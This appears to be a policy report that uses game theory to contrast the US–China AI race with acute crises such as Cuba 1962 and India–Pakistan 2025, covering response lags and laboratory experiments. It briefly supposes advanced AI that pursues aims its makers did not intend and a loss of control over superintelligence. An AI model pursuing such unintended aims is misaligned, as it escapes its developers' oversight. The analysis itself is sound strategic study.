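# Why slow-moving AI races differ from acute crisis standoffs

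## What counts as a crisis, what counts as a race, and where Chicken fits

Companies in the United States and China are competing to build more capable artificial intelligence (AI), and many officials and executives describe this as a race between the two countries. They and the scholars who advise them often reason about it using models from the Cold War, when strategists studied how nuclear powers behave in a confrontation. The best known of these models is Chicken, a game in which each side wants the other to give way and the worst outcome comes if neither does. It is named after a dare in which two drivers head straight at each other and the first to swerve loses.

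How well the model applies to the AI race depends on how closely the race resembles the confrontations that inspired the model. An acute crisis is a confrontation in which leaders see a grave threat, little time to respond and a higher risk of fighting. A slow-moving race is a rivalry over capability that builds through many steps over years, with no single decisive encounter. Both can end badly, and a race can produce a crisis, but leaders face different choices in each.

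### What makes a crisis

The political scientist Charles Hermann (1969), in *International Crisis as a Situational Variable*, defined a crisis as a situation that decision-makers perceive as threatening goals they rank highly, allowing little time to respond before it changes, and coming as a surprise. He expected that in a crisis the most senior officials would decide for themselves, ignore normal procedure, rely on rough analogies with past episodes, and react too strongly or too weakly. He offered these as hypotheses for others to test.

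Hermann also considered situations that lack one or more of these conditions. He called a situation with high threat but plenty of time and advance warning "deliberative". His example is the American response to the first Soviet atomic explosion in August 1949 and the communist victory in China that followed. Washington had expected a Soviet bomb, but not until 1952 or 1953. Officials wrote a long strategy paper, NSC-68, which recommended a large military build-up, and argued over it through the spring of 1950 until the attack on South Korea settled the argument. Hermann thought that in such situations many agencies take part, and groups commit themselves to rival proposals and then bargain hard over them. Governments' handling of advanced AI looks much more like this than like an acute crisis.

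*International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004* (ICB; Brecher and Wilkenfeld 2007), the main catalogue of modern crises, defines a foreign policy crisis as a situation in which a state's highest leaders perceive a threat to basic values, a finite time for response and a high probability of military hostilities. Unlike Hermann's definition, this one leaves out surprise, includes the danger of fighting, and sets a looser time condition, since the time available need only be finite. The AI race as a whole still doesn't meet it. Some leaders see the race as a threat to basic values, but they face no deadline, and few expect fighting over it soon.

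### How long crises last

Many crises last months, so the common contrast between crises that take days or weeks and races that take years is only partly right. In *Military Coalitions and Crisis Duration*, Chiba and Johnson (2019) measured 255 crises from 1946 to 2001 in the ICB data, keeping only those with at least two states in dispute. They lasted from 2 days to 1,462 days, or four years. The median was 70 days, and a minority of very long crises raised the mean to about 146. Chiba and Johnson estimate that a military coalition adds about 284 days, because allies must bargain with each other as well as with the adversary.

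The sample leaves out many crises. The catalogue now covers 512 between 1918 and 2021, according to the International Crisis Behavior Project's *Version 16* (2025). A larger limitation is that the project's coders end a crisis when the participants feel that relations have returned to normal, which may be long after the decisions that mattered. Those decisions can be made very quickly. By Hermann's account, President Truman first met his advisers on Korea on a Sunday evening in June 1950 and committed ground troops early that Friday. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, about a week passed between President Kennedy's first meeting and the order for a blockade.

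"Days or weeks" is therefore a fair description of the decision window but not of the whole episode. Some crises last longer than some phases of a race, so a better dividing line is whether leaders believe they must act before a certain time or face war or a serious loss.

### Chicken in numbers

Chicken reduces a crisis to one choice. Two states each decide whether to hold firm or swerve, without knowing what the other will do. In the table below, A's payoff comes first. The numbers are illustrative, and only their ranking matters.

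| | B swerves | B holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A holds firm** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If B holds firm, A does better to swerve and lose 1 than to crash and lose 10. If B swerves, A does better to hold firm and gain 1. The same goes for B. The game thus has two equilibria in pure strategies, meaning pairs of definite choices from which neither side would gain by departing alone. In one, A holds firm and B swerves, and in the other, B holds firm and A swerves. Each side prefers the equilibrium in which it holds firm, and the payoffs don't determine which one occurs.

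A third equilibrium is mixed, with both sides choosing at random. Let *p* be the chance that B holds firm. A's average payoff is then −*p* for swerving and (1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 1 − 11*p*, for holding firm. The two are equal when *p* is 1/10. If each side holds firm one time in ten, neither can raise its average payoff by changing its own odds, and they crash one time in a hundred. If the crash is ten times worse, at −100, *p* falls to 1/100 and the chance of a crash falls to one in ten thousand. In this model, players are more careful when a crash would be worse, which is the hopeful reading of nuclear deterrence.

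In Chicken, a crash is so terrible that a threat to cause one is hard to believe. The economist Thomas Schelling addressed this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with the "threat that leaves something to chance". A state can take a step, such as putting forces on alert or sending ships close to the other side's, that could lead to disaster through accident, panic or a subordinate's mistake, even if the state never chooses disaster. Schelling compared the brink to a curved slope that gets steeper, on which a person may slip without deciding to jump. Brinkmanship means raising a shared risk that neither side fully controls and waiting for the rival to find it intolerable.

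The payoffs in the table give a rough idea of how much risk is tolerable. Suppose A is sure that B will soon give way. If A holds on, its payoff is 1 if no accident happens first and −10 if one does. If A gives way now, its payoff is −1. A should hold on as long as the risk of an accident is below 2 in 11, about 18%. If A's payoff from giving way were −4 instead, the limit would rise to 5 in 11, about 45%. As the danger grows, the side with less at stake should reach its limit first.

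In *What Is Escalation?*, Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues (2024) analysed the sequence of events in 475 crises. Ultimatums and broken-off negotiations tended to occur when more of the crisis was still to come, while clashes, retreats and mediation tended to occur near the end. The results supported neither the classic view that firm threats restrain an opponent nor the classic view that threats provoke one. They measured length in steps of a written narrative rather than in days, and their method cannot establish causation, so the findings do not refute Schelling. But anyone applying brinkmanship to AI is relying on a theory of how pressure could work, one that lacks strong statistical support even in crises.

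### What makes a race

In a widely used 1958 definition, the political scientist Samuel Huntington described an arms race as a competitive, step-by-step peacetime build-up of arms by two states or coalitions, caused by conflicting aims or mutual fear. Fear alone can be enough to cause one, through what scholars call the security dilemma. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the American research organisation RAND, describes how this happens. One state arms for its own safety, its neighbours cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and they arm in reply.

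In Chicken, each player moves once and the result is immediate. In an arms race, each government chooses how much to build, then chooses again next year after seeing some of what the other has done. It can fall behind and recover, or slow down without surrendering anything in particular. Most steps bring no collision, and any harm may come from the accumulated total. Hermann recognised that small changes can add up to a profound shift in international affairs, but he excluded such shifts from his definition of crisis because no abrupt break marks them.

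### The AI race in late 2026

The direct competitors are frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax in China. They compete for customers and technical leadership, and several openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the RAND study defines as AI that can stand in for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Superintelligence would go beyond AGI and be far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Governments hope for military advantage, economic growth and influence over technical standards.

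The legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson recount in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (May 2026) that President Trump revoked his predecessor's safety reporting requirements for AI companies soon after taking office in 2025, and that six months later the White House published an action plan aimed at "global dominance" in AI. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has ordered AI into a variety of military systems on the ground that "speed wins". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that Trump was still declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026, amid calls for a slowdown. Yet his administration has also repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced chips and let the chipmaker Nvidia ship its H200 processors to China under certain conditions, which a government bent on winning at all costs would be unlikely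 to do.

### Which game is it?

Abraham and colleagues built their model to find out when two countries would hold back. Each chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that reaches AGI first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first; if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to *x*. Acceleration by either country harms both by *c*, the expected harm from accidents, misuse or war. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*.

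The type of game depends on whether *c* is larger than the gain from accelerating alone. Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, so that this gain is 16. If *c* is 10, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. If *c* is 30, it is a coordination game, in which joint restraint and joint acceleration are both stable.

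This model cannot produce Chicken, because the second country to accelerate adds no danger. The RAND team mentions extra risk when both accelerate as a possible extension. The last column shows that a further penalty of 30 when both accelerate changes the game again.

| Payoffs to countries 1 and 2 | *c* = 10: Prisoner's Dilemma | *c* = 30: coordination game | *c* = 10, plus 30 if both accelerate: Chicken |
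|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep to baseline | 60, 60 | 60, 60 | 60, 60 |
| Only country 1 accelerates | 66, 34 | 46, 14 | 66, 34 |
| Both accelerate | 50, 50 | 30, 30 | 20, 20 |

Chicken fits the AI race only if countries believe both that racing alone is safe enough to be worth it and that racing together is so dangerous that they would rather slow down and lose. People who think that any careless project could end in catastrophe should not expect Chicken, because in their view a rival's racing already creates most of the risk, and slowing down alone would reduce it only slightly.

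Critics who reject the Prisoner's Dilemma label start from the probability of catastrophe. Suppose building superintelligence first is worth *W*, losing control of it costs *D*, and control fails with probability *q*. If the rival holds back, the expected payoff is (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* from building and zero from holding back too. Restraint is therefore better once *q* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). Someone who thinks losing control is nine times as bad as victory is good should prefer mutual restraint at any risk above 10%.

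The RAND study allows for this case, so the disagreement is about the size of the numbers. The critics are right that rivalry alone does not create a Prisoner's Dilemma, but a coordination game does not guarantee restraint. In the middle column above, a country should hold back only if it is at least 53% confident that the other will. A government that cannot check on its rival may never be that confident.

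In a second version of the model, the countries earn returns every round until AGI arrives. While AGI seems far off, those returns matter most, and restraint can last if cautious development yields higher returns than haste. As AGI seems closer, the prize for being first matters more. Commercial competition probably rewards haste before AGI arrives, so it is hard to make caution more rewarding without penalizing countries that abandon restraint. Such a penalty works only if the other side can detect the breach.

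### Is it a race at all?

Arbel and Tokson object to calling AI competition a race. They argue that it has no finish line and that a lead is hard to keep because knowledge leaks. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a comparable one four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chip-making machinery have lasted decades, and that AI able to improve itself could in principle make a lead permanent, though they doubt it would. Their argument counts against seeing AI competition as a sprint with a single winner. They instead describe an ongoing competition with no clear end state, which is a slow-moving race as this report uses the term.

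Rendall and colleagues also question whether both countries are racing. They see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Public behaviour is weak evidence about secret intentions, and they cite an October 2025 NBC News report that talk of superintelligence was beginning in China. Still, those who assert a two-sided race to superintelligence bear the burden of proof, and they have not met it. The commercial and military rivalry is much better documented. Rendall and colleagues warn, as Arbel and Tokson do, that believing in a race can start one.

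The word "race" covers several contests. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) uses no single definition of a race, and its editors point to an article that counts five separate races between the United States and China alone.

The AI rivalry differs from Chicken in five ways. It advances by many steps, so no single choice to hold or swerve decides it. It has no agreed stopping point. It has both civilian and military purposes, and the same data centre can serve office software and military planning. Much of the progress is hidden, and the political scientist Sarah Kreps sees the main danger in a long, ambiguous period before AGI in which states misjudge one another. Private companies make most of the moves, whereas the RAND model assumes that governments steer them.

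## What made the Cuban missile crisis possible to settle

In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The two governments came close to war but reached a settlement within two weeks. The episode is the standard real-world example of the game of Chicken. But President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had several advantages that rivals in a slow race may lack.

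### From the photographs to the line at sea

Kennedy had set a limit before he knew that the Soviets had crossed it. In early September he warned that offensive weapons in Cuba would raise the gravest issues, and Soviet officials then assured him they were sending none. Kennedy (1962), in *Letter From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev, October 25, 1962*, reminded Khrushchev of both the warning and the assurances. An American U-2 spy plane photographed missile sites on October 14, and analysts identified medium-range missiles in the pictures the next day, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents. Kennedy learned of the missiles on October 16.

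Kennedy kept the discovery of the missiles secret for six days while he and his advisers chose a response. In November he said that an early leak could have been a disaster because he had not yet settled his policy or consulted his allies (Kennedy 1962, *The President's News Conference*). On October 18 he met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, at the White House. According to the historian James Hershberg in *New Evidence on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, neither man mentioned the missiles, although Kennedy had the photographs in his desk drawer. Kennedy said three times that he could assure Khrushchev the United States would not attack Cuba. Gromyko cabled Moscow that the situation was "completely satisfactory".

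The American military had been preparing for an air strike, an invasion or both. Kennedy instead chose a naval blockade of weapons shipments, which he called a quarantine, and announced it on television on October 22. The blockade could keep out more weapons without an attack on Cuba, and it left the next move to Khrushchev. But it did nothing about the missiles already on the island.

Khrushchev (1962) protested in *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 24, 1962* that Kennedy had given him an ultimatum, but Soviet ships were already turning away. By October 25, apparently only tankers were still on course, according to an intelligence note in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961-1963, Volume XI*. The crew of one tanker, the *Bucharest*, told the Americans that it was carrying petroleum products, and the navy let it through. Both governments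 could see whether each ship stopped, turned or kept going, so Khrushchev could respect the quarantine line even as his letters condemned it.

### The letters and the secret promise

On October 26 Khrushchev wrote privately to Kennedy to suggest a way out. The State Department's Office of the Historian quotes the passage in which he asked Kennedy to promise that the United States would not attack Cuba and would restrain others from doing so. The next day he sent a second letter, with a copy to the acting head of the United Nations, that also asked the United States to remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey.

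Kennedy based his public answer on Khrushchev's first letter. In *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter* (1962), he asked the Soviets to stop work on the bases and make the weapons inoperable under United Nations arrangements. In return, he would lift the quarantine and promise not to invade Cuba.

The missiles in Turkey were harder to settle because NATO had formally decided to put the Jupiters there, and Kennedy feared that a public trade would split the alliance. On the evening of October 27 his brother Robert, the attorney general, met alone with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Dobrynin (1962), in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy*, reported that Robert offered to withdraw the missiles in four to five months, as long as the president did not have to say anything about it in public. Besides the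 two brothers, only two or three people in Washington knew about the offer.

Robert Kennedy gave a different version in *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (1962). He wrote that he had ruled out any quid pro quo. He also wrote that he was sure the matter could be resolved satisfactorily after four or five months, but someone crossed that sentence out by hand.

The two records agree that Robert Kennedy wanted an answer by the next day. He denied that this was an ultimatum, although in his own version he added that if the Soviets did not remove the bases, the Americans would. In Dobrynin's version, Kennedy also warned that if American planes began to return fire, they would start a chain reaction that would be very hard to stop. This warning is close to the shared risk at the centre of Schelling's brinkmanship, but Kennedy's fear may have been entirely sincere, since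 Dobrynin had never seen him so upset.

Khrushchev accepted on October 28, and the Soviet news agency TASS distributed his answer in English.

### The working parts of the settlement

Six features of the crisis made this outcome possible, and the first two concern time. First, the crisis began with a specific, dated event that both sides recognised. Hershberg points out that it began on October 16 for Kennedy and only on October 22 for Moscow, but after the broadcast both governments knew what the dispute was about and what would end it. Second, there was a deadline. Work on the missile sites was continuing, and Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that the Americans would have to decide within 12 or possibly 24 hours. Such a deadline is dangerous, but it discourages haggling. Robert Kennedy asked that Khrushchev send a clear answer in principle and avoid a long discussion.

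The two leaders could also commit their states. Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles from Cuba without consulting its leader, Fidel Castro. Kennedy promised to withdraw weapons that NATO had approved, and he did so without asking NATO. Orders followed quickly. On October 28, the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, told his commander in Cuba to begin dismantling the missiles (*Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*, 1962).

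Khrushchev backed down publicly, but Kennedy could hide his own concession. Dobrynin (1962) reported in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* that when he brought a letter setting out the Turkish part of the bargain, Robert Kennedy confirmed the understanding but refused to put it in writing. The US Air Force dismantled the Jupiters in April 1963. According to the National Security Archive (2023), its leaders did not know about the deal and had instructions to make the missiles "unidentifiable". Senior Kennedy administration officials denied for years that there had been an explicit promise.

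Secrecy let Kennedy make a trade that he thought he could not defend in public. The trade worked partly because he gave up little. In a memoir that the National Security Archive quotes, Khrushchev called the promise to remove the Jupiter missiles "symbolic" because they were already obsolete. Secrecy also distorted the lesson that later readers drew. Each leader gave something up, but in the public record Khrushchev swerved and Kennedy held firm, as in a game of Chicken. The case therefore offers less support for standing firm than it once seemed to.

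The last feature was that the United States could photograph Soviet compliance. In *Radio and Television Remarks on the Dismantling of Soviet Missile Bases*, Kennedy (1962) announced on November 2 that aerial pictures and other evidence showed the Soviets crating the missiles and destroying the fixed installations. American ships then inspected the departing cargo at sea. The number of missiles leaving matched Moscow's stated total, which was close to the American estimate. Nuclear warheads are much smaller than missiles, and Kennedy could cite only a Soviet statement that they had been removed. He accepted that gap. A warhead without a missile or bomber to carry it was much less of a threat to American cities.

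### Where the tidy picture fails

Neither leader fully controlled his own forces. On October 27 a Soviet anti-aircraft regiment shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed the pilot. Soviet troops had orders to hold fire unless attacked, but some commanders thought this let them shoot if they sensed an attack coming, according to HistoryNet. Malinovsky (1962) told Khrushchev that the regiment had fired to stop the Americans from getting the photographs. In his telegram to Cuba he complained that the local command had been "too hasty", since an agreement was emerging.

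The shot could have ruined the settlement by putting President Kennedy under strong pressure to retaliate and by threatening the reconnaissance flights, which Robert Kennedy described to Dobrynin as the only quick way to follow work on the bases. The Americans also took risks that could have got out of hand. They used depth charges against Soviet submarines, and Robert Kennedy recalled that the president was most worried in the minutes after he learned of this.

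Each side also misread the other. Some American officials suspected that the missiles were meant to draw attention away from Berlin, a long-standing dispute between the two powers. Anastas Mikoyan, one of Khrushchev's colleagues, told Castro in November that Moscow had done the reverse, talking up Berlin to distract the Americans from Cuba. American intelligence also estimated that there were 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet "technicians" on the island, when there were about 43,000 troops, some with nuclear cruise missiles near the American base at Guantánamo, according to Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010). An American invasion could therefore have met nuclear weapons on the beaches or soon after.

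The dispute continued for 23 days after October 28, more than three times as long as the public confrontation before it. Kennedy's limit covered "offensive weapons", and the two sides disagreed about whether Soviet Il-28 jet bombers counted. Records published by the State Department show that Soviet negotiators said Cuba had no offensive weapons and could judge its own defensive needs, while the Americans insisted that planes able to carry nuclear warheads had to be removed. On November 20, Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the bombers within 30 days and let the Americans count them as they left, and Kennedy lifted the quarantine the same day.

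Some terms never took effect as written. Castro refused to admit inspectors, so the Americans relied on their own surveillance, and Kennedy's promise not to invade remained conditional on proper verification. A White House memo from the Nixon years, published by the Office of the Historian, describes the understanding as implicit and "never formally buttoned down". The understanding still held because the missiles had gone and the United States did not invade.

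Historians still disagree about how much credit the leaders deserve. Most have treated the outcome as Kennedy's great triumph, according to the historian Barton Bernstein in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*. Critics answer that he should have accepted the missiles, or at least tried private diplomacy before the quarantine, because removing them was not worth the risk of nuclear war. The Cold War International History Project (2024) reports that Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, came to question the whole idea of crisis management.

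Luck clearly mattered. A second shootdown, or one during an attack on the missile sites, might have started a war even though everything else the settlement needed was in place. But luck does not explain why Khrushchev accepted within a day of the secret offer. The two frightened leaders could reach a bargain quickly because of the six features, and they were lucky that war did not break out first.

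### The India–Pakistan fighting of May 2025

A single case cannot show which of these features a settlement needs. A recent crisis between two other nuclear powers provides a check.

On April 22, 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. Shortly after midnight on May 7, India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir that it linked to terrorist groups. In the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), the political scientist Christopher Clary argues that the clash could have ended that day. India had hit its targets, and Pakistan had apparently shot down several Indian aircraft. Pakistani leaders seem to have decided that this would not deter further attacks, and four days of drone, missile and artillery fire followed.

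Both sides tried to limit their attacks, but they often disagreed about what counted as a reply. Pakistan appears to have sent drones into India on the night of May 7, while its military spokesmen denied it. When India hit Pakistani air defences the next morning, it presented the strike as a proportionate response. The strike looked like new aggression to a public that had heard only the denials.

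On the night of May 9 India struck at least eleven sites, including the Nur Khan air base near Pakistan's capital, little more than a kilometre from the offices responsible for Pakistan's nuclear planning. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026), based on 30 interviews with experts and former officials from both countries, identifies the Nur Khan strike as the most serious risk of unintended escalation. The former Indian officers McClafferty interviewed said it was not aimed at nuclear facilities, but Pakistan could have taken it as preparation for an attack on its nuclear command.

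| Working part in 1962 | Was it present in May 2025? |
|---|---|
| Dated trigger both sides recognised | No. India dated the crisis from the April 22 attack, and Pakistan from the May 7 strikes. |
| Deadline | Only a loose one. American officials feared a sharp escalation over the weekend, but neither side set a time limit. |
| Leaders able to commit their states | Yes. Political and military leaders on both sides could order a halt and enforce it. |
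| Visible act of giving way | No. Both governments declared victory. |
| Concession that could be hidden | Unknown. American officials spoke of talks and trade benefits, and India denied agreeing to either. |
| Compliance that could be photographed | Not needed in the same way. Each army could tell whether the other had stopped firing. |

The fighting stopped with outside help. On May 8 the American vice president, J.D. Vance, called the conflict "none of our business". The next day, after alarming new intelligence, he telephoned India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, to urge restraint. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, spoke to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir. According to the Stimson Center, Rubio appears to have won Pakistan's agreement to a ceasefire either in that call or in one with the foreign minister soon afterwards.

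That morning the Pakistani military announced a meeting of the authority that controls the country's nuclear weapons. About three hours later the defence minister said that no meeting had been scheduled. Pakistan's director of military operations had meanwhile tried and failed to reach his Indian counterpart on their hotline at 9:15 a.m. Indian time. The two spoke at 1:15 p.m. and agreed to a ceasefire at 3:30 p.m., about twelve and a half hours after the strike on Nur Khan.

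The importance of each factor is disputed. Pakistan thanked Washington, while India insisted that the two countries had reached the agreement themselves after a Pakistani request. McClafferty credits outside mediation and the hotline, but notes that the officers on the line could only settle terms once political leaders had decided to stop. She is more doubtful about the competing claims of victory, which let both governments stop without appearing to back down. She finds no evidence that these claims were decisive, and they may make restraint harder next time. India now believes it has room for conventional strikes below the nuclear threshold, while Pakistan believes its response removed that room.

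A crisis can therefore stop without an agreed starting point, a formal deadline or a public retreat. In both cases, leaders could order their forces to halt and had a reliable way to see whether the other side had done so. But the 1962 bargain removed the weapons that had caused the crisis, while the 2025 ceasefire left the dispute over Kashmir and terrorism unresolved. Stopping was enough in May 2025 because the immediate danger came from the firing itself. When the danger comes from a capability that a rival is building, the two sides also have to agree on what to give up and how to check that it is gone.

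## Many small steps instead of one large one

Rivals build a capability like advanced AI in steps. They buy chips, build data centres, train a model and then train a better one, and each step gives the other side some time to react before the next. Because each side can respond to what the other does, neither gains much by abandoning mutual restraint. Power also shifts gradually, so a state that is falling behind does not have to choose immediately between fighting and submitting. Both effects weaken as the race speeds up, but a race can be too fast for the second effect while still slow enough for the first.

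### The response lag

The response lag is the time between a rival's move and an effective answer to it, including the time needed to notice the move. In October 1962 it was eight days, from the U-2 flight over Cuba to Kennedy's announcement of the quarantine. It was much longer after the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, and American officials were still arguing over a military build-up ten months later. In one recent example from commercial AI, DeepSeek took four months to release a model comparable to OpenAI's first reasoning model.

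The standard theory of how rivals restrain each other over time uses a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Let *R* be what each side gets when both hold back, *T* what a side gets by racing while the other holds back, and *P* what each gets when both race, with *T* > *R* > *P*. Both would race in a single round, but over many rounds each can hold back until the other races, then race from then on.

A side that keeps to the bargain gets *R* in every round. A side that breaks it gets *T* once and *P* ever after. Let the discount factor δ be the value today of one unit of payoff a round from now. Keeping to the bargain is then worth *R*/(1 − δ), and breaking it is worth *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Restraint pays as long as

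δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the factor must be at least 2/4, or 0.5.

An AI race has no fixed rounds. The response lag serves as the length of a round, because a side that breaks the bargain collects *T* only until the other side responds. If the lag is *L* years, the discount factor is e^(−*rL*), where *r* is the yearly rate at which a side discounts the future. That rate combines impatience with the chance that the race will end before a payoff arrives.

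Suppose ordinary impatience is 0.05 a year. If the race will last another ten years on average, the chance of its ending adds 0.1 to the yearly rate, so *r* is 0.15. If it will last another six months on average, that chance adds 2, so *r* is 2.05.

| Response lag | Discount factor, race likely to last ten years | Discount factor, race likely to last six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.99 | 0.84 |
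| 4 months | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 12 months | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| Longest lag that still supports restraint | 4.6 years | 4.1 months |

A government that needs a year to respond can deter cheating in the ten-year race, but it is far too slow in the six-month race. A four-month lag, like DeepSeek's, is barely short enough for the six-month race.

These figures probably make the short race look better than it is, because they leave out any payoff from the race ending. Suppose a side gains an extra 10 if the race ends while it is racing and its rival is holding back. If the other payoffs are yearly rates, this raises *T* from 5 to 6 in the long race and from 5 to 25 in the short one, which is twenty times as likely to end in any given week. The longest tolerable lag falls to 3.4 years in the long race and about 15 days in the short one. No government is likely to detect a secret training run, agree on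 a reply and carry it out in 15 days.

Shortening the lag raises the discount factor, just as making both sides more patient would, and it is usually easier. The blog Overcoming Bias argues that it is hard to make people care more about the future but often easier to make them interact more frequently. Governments can shorten the lag by detecting breaches sooner and deciding in advance how to respond.

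Meeting the condition makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it, because two rivals that each expect the other to race will both race, however patient they are. The argument also depends on the end date being uncertain. If both sides know which round is the last, both will race in it, so neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

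In the RAND study *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that the two sides end up sabotaging each other when the contest is a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma. Root then adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems, and AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend. These risks could create conditions for cooperation.

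### Why the threat is weaker in Chicken

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a threat to race in reply is easy to believe because each side would choose to race anyway. In Chicken, the threat is hard to believe because it means a crash in every later round, which would hurt the punisher far more than swerving, and the rival knows this. The formula assumes the threat would be carried out, so restraint looks very easy to sustain. With the earlier payoffs of 1 for holding firm alone, 0 when both swerve and −10 for a crash, it requires a discount factor of only 1/11.

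The believable punishments are milder, so they deter only more patient offenders. In one, the offender must do all the swerving from then on and receives −1 each round. This works only if the offender's discount factor is at least 1/2 and both sides agree on who must now give way. An offender that has just held firm successfully may expect the other side to keep yielding.

Another option is for both sides to play the mixed equilibrium, in which each holds firm one time in ten. The offender's average payoff is then −0.1, and the factor must be at least 10/11. Even in the race likely to last ten years, the lag must then be less than eight months.

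Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal for states to deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, faces a similar problem. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND researcher argues that the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

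A gradual race puts less pressure on governments, because a small step needs only a small response. A government can tighten export controls for a year or fund a competing project without risking disaster. But a gradual race also favours salami tactics, in which a state advances by steps that are each too small to provoke a response.

### Two experiments in continuous time

Economists have tested in the laboratory whether fast responses produce cooperation. In *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012), pairs of students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, played a Prisoner's Dilemma for 60 seconds at a time, with a new partner each time. Each player earned 10 points when both cooperated and 4 or 8 when both defected. When only one defected, the defector earned 14 or 18 and the cooperator earned nothing.

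Sessions differed in how quickly players could react. In continuous play, they could switch at any time and saw the other's choice at once. In a second version, the minute was split into eight equal subperiods, and players saw the other's choice only at the end of each one. In a one-shot version, they saw it only at the end of the minute. The table gives the median share of time that pairs spent in mutual cooperation once they had gained some experience.

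| Payoff for defecting alone / for mutual defection | Continuous | Eight subperiods | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 / 4 | 93.1% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 / 4 | 89.0% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 / 8 | 90.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 / 8 | 81.1% | 0% | 0% |
| All payoffs | 89.3% | 25% | 0% |

In continuous play, the median player took about 0.6 seconds, or 1% of the game, to respond to a defection, so players had almost nothing to gain by defecting or to lose by offering to cooperate. When someone defected before the last ten seconds, the pair returned to cooperation in 85% of cases, but cooperation collapsed in the last few seconds.

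Friedman and Oprea then varied the lag by dividing the minute into 2 to 60 subperiods, with payoffs of 18 and 4. Cooperation never took hold with two or four subperiods. It rose almost linearly as the subperiods became shorter, and with 60 it was close to the level of continuous play.

The researchers had predicted this pattern. Let *x* be the payoff for defecting alone, *y* the payoff for mutual defection and τ the lag as a fraction of the whole game, with mutual cooperation paying 10. A player who keeps cooperating too long loses at most (*x* + *y* − 10)τ, which is tiny when the lag is short, while a player who defects much too early loses the gains from cooperation for the rest of the game. If players tolerate small losses, their predicted cooperation rate is 1 − √2·*x*τ/(10 − *y*). When *x* is 18 and *y* is 4, each extra 1% of lag lowers the predicted rate by about 4 percentage points,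 and cooperation should disappear once the lag reaches about 24% of the game.

This is the best evidence that rivals in a slow race can restrain themselves, and it suggests comparing the response lag with the time left in the race. Two governments that expect eight more years of racing, and need a year to notice and respond to each other's moves, are in roughly the same position as the students with eight subperiods. Those students' cooperation depended heavily on the payoffs, and it failed entirely when mutual defection was nearly as good as mutual cooperation.

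Earlier experiments that Friedman and Oprea review support the same conclusion. In ten-round games, most experienced players cooperated at first, but cooperation began to decline around the fifth round and was rare after the eighth.

The laboratory conditions also favored cooperation more than an AI race would. Players saw every move, had only cents at stake and could not win outright by being ahead at the end. They had two choices, whereas a government can accelerate a little or a lot. That last difference may matter a great deal, since Martinez Martinez and Normann found that cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma falls sharply when players can choose from a continuous range of actions.

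Fast responses increased restraint much less in Chicken. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, used the same software for Hawk-Dove, which is Chicken under another name. A Hawk holds firm and a Dove swerves. Two Doves got 9 points each, and two Hawks got nothing. When a Hawk met a Dove, the Hawk got 15 and the Dove got 3. The players, usually 12 to a session, could switch between Hawk and Dove at any moment during two-minute periods.

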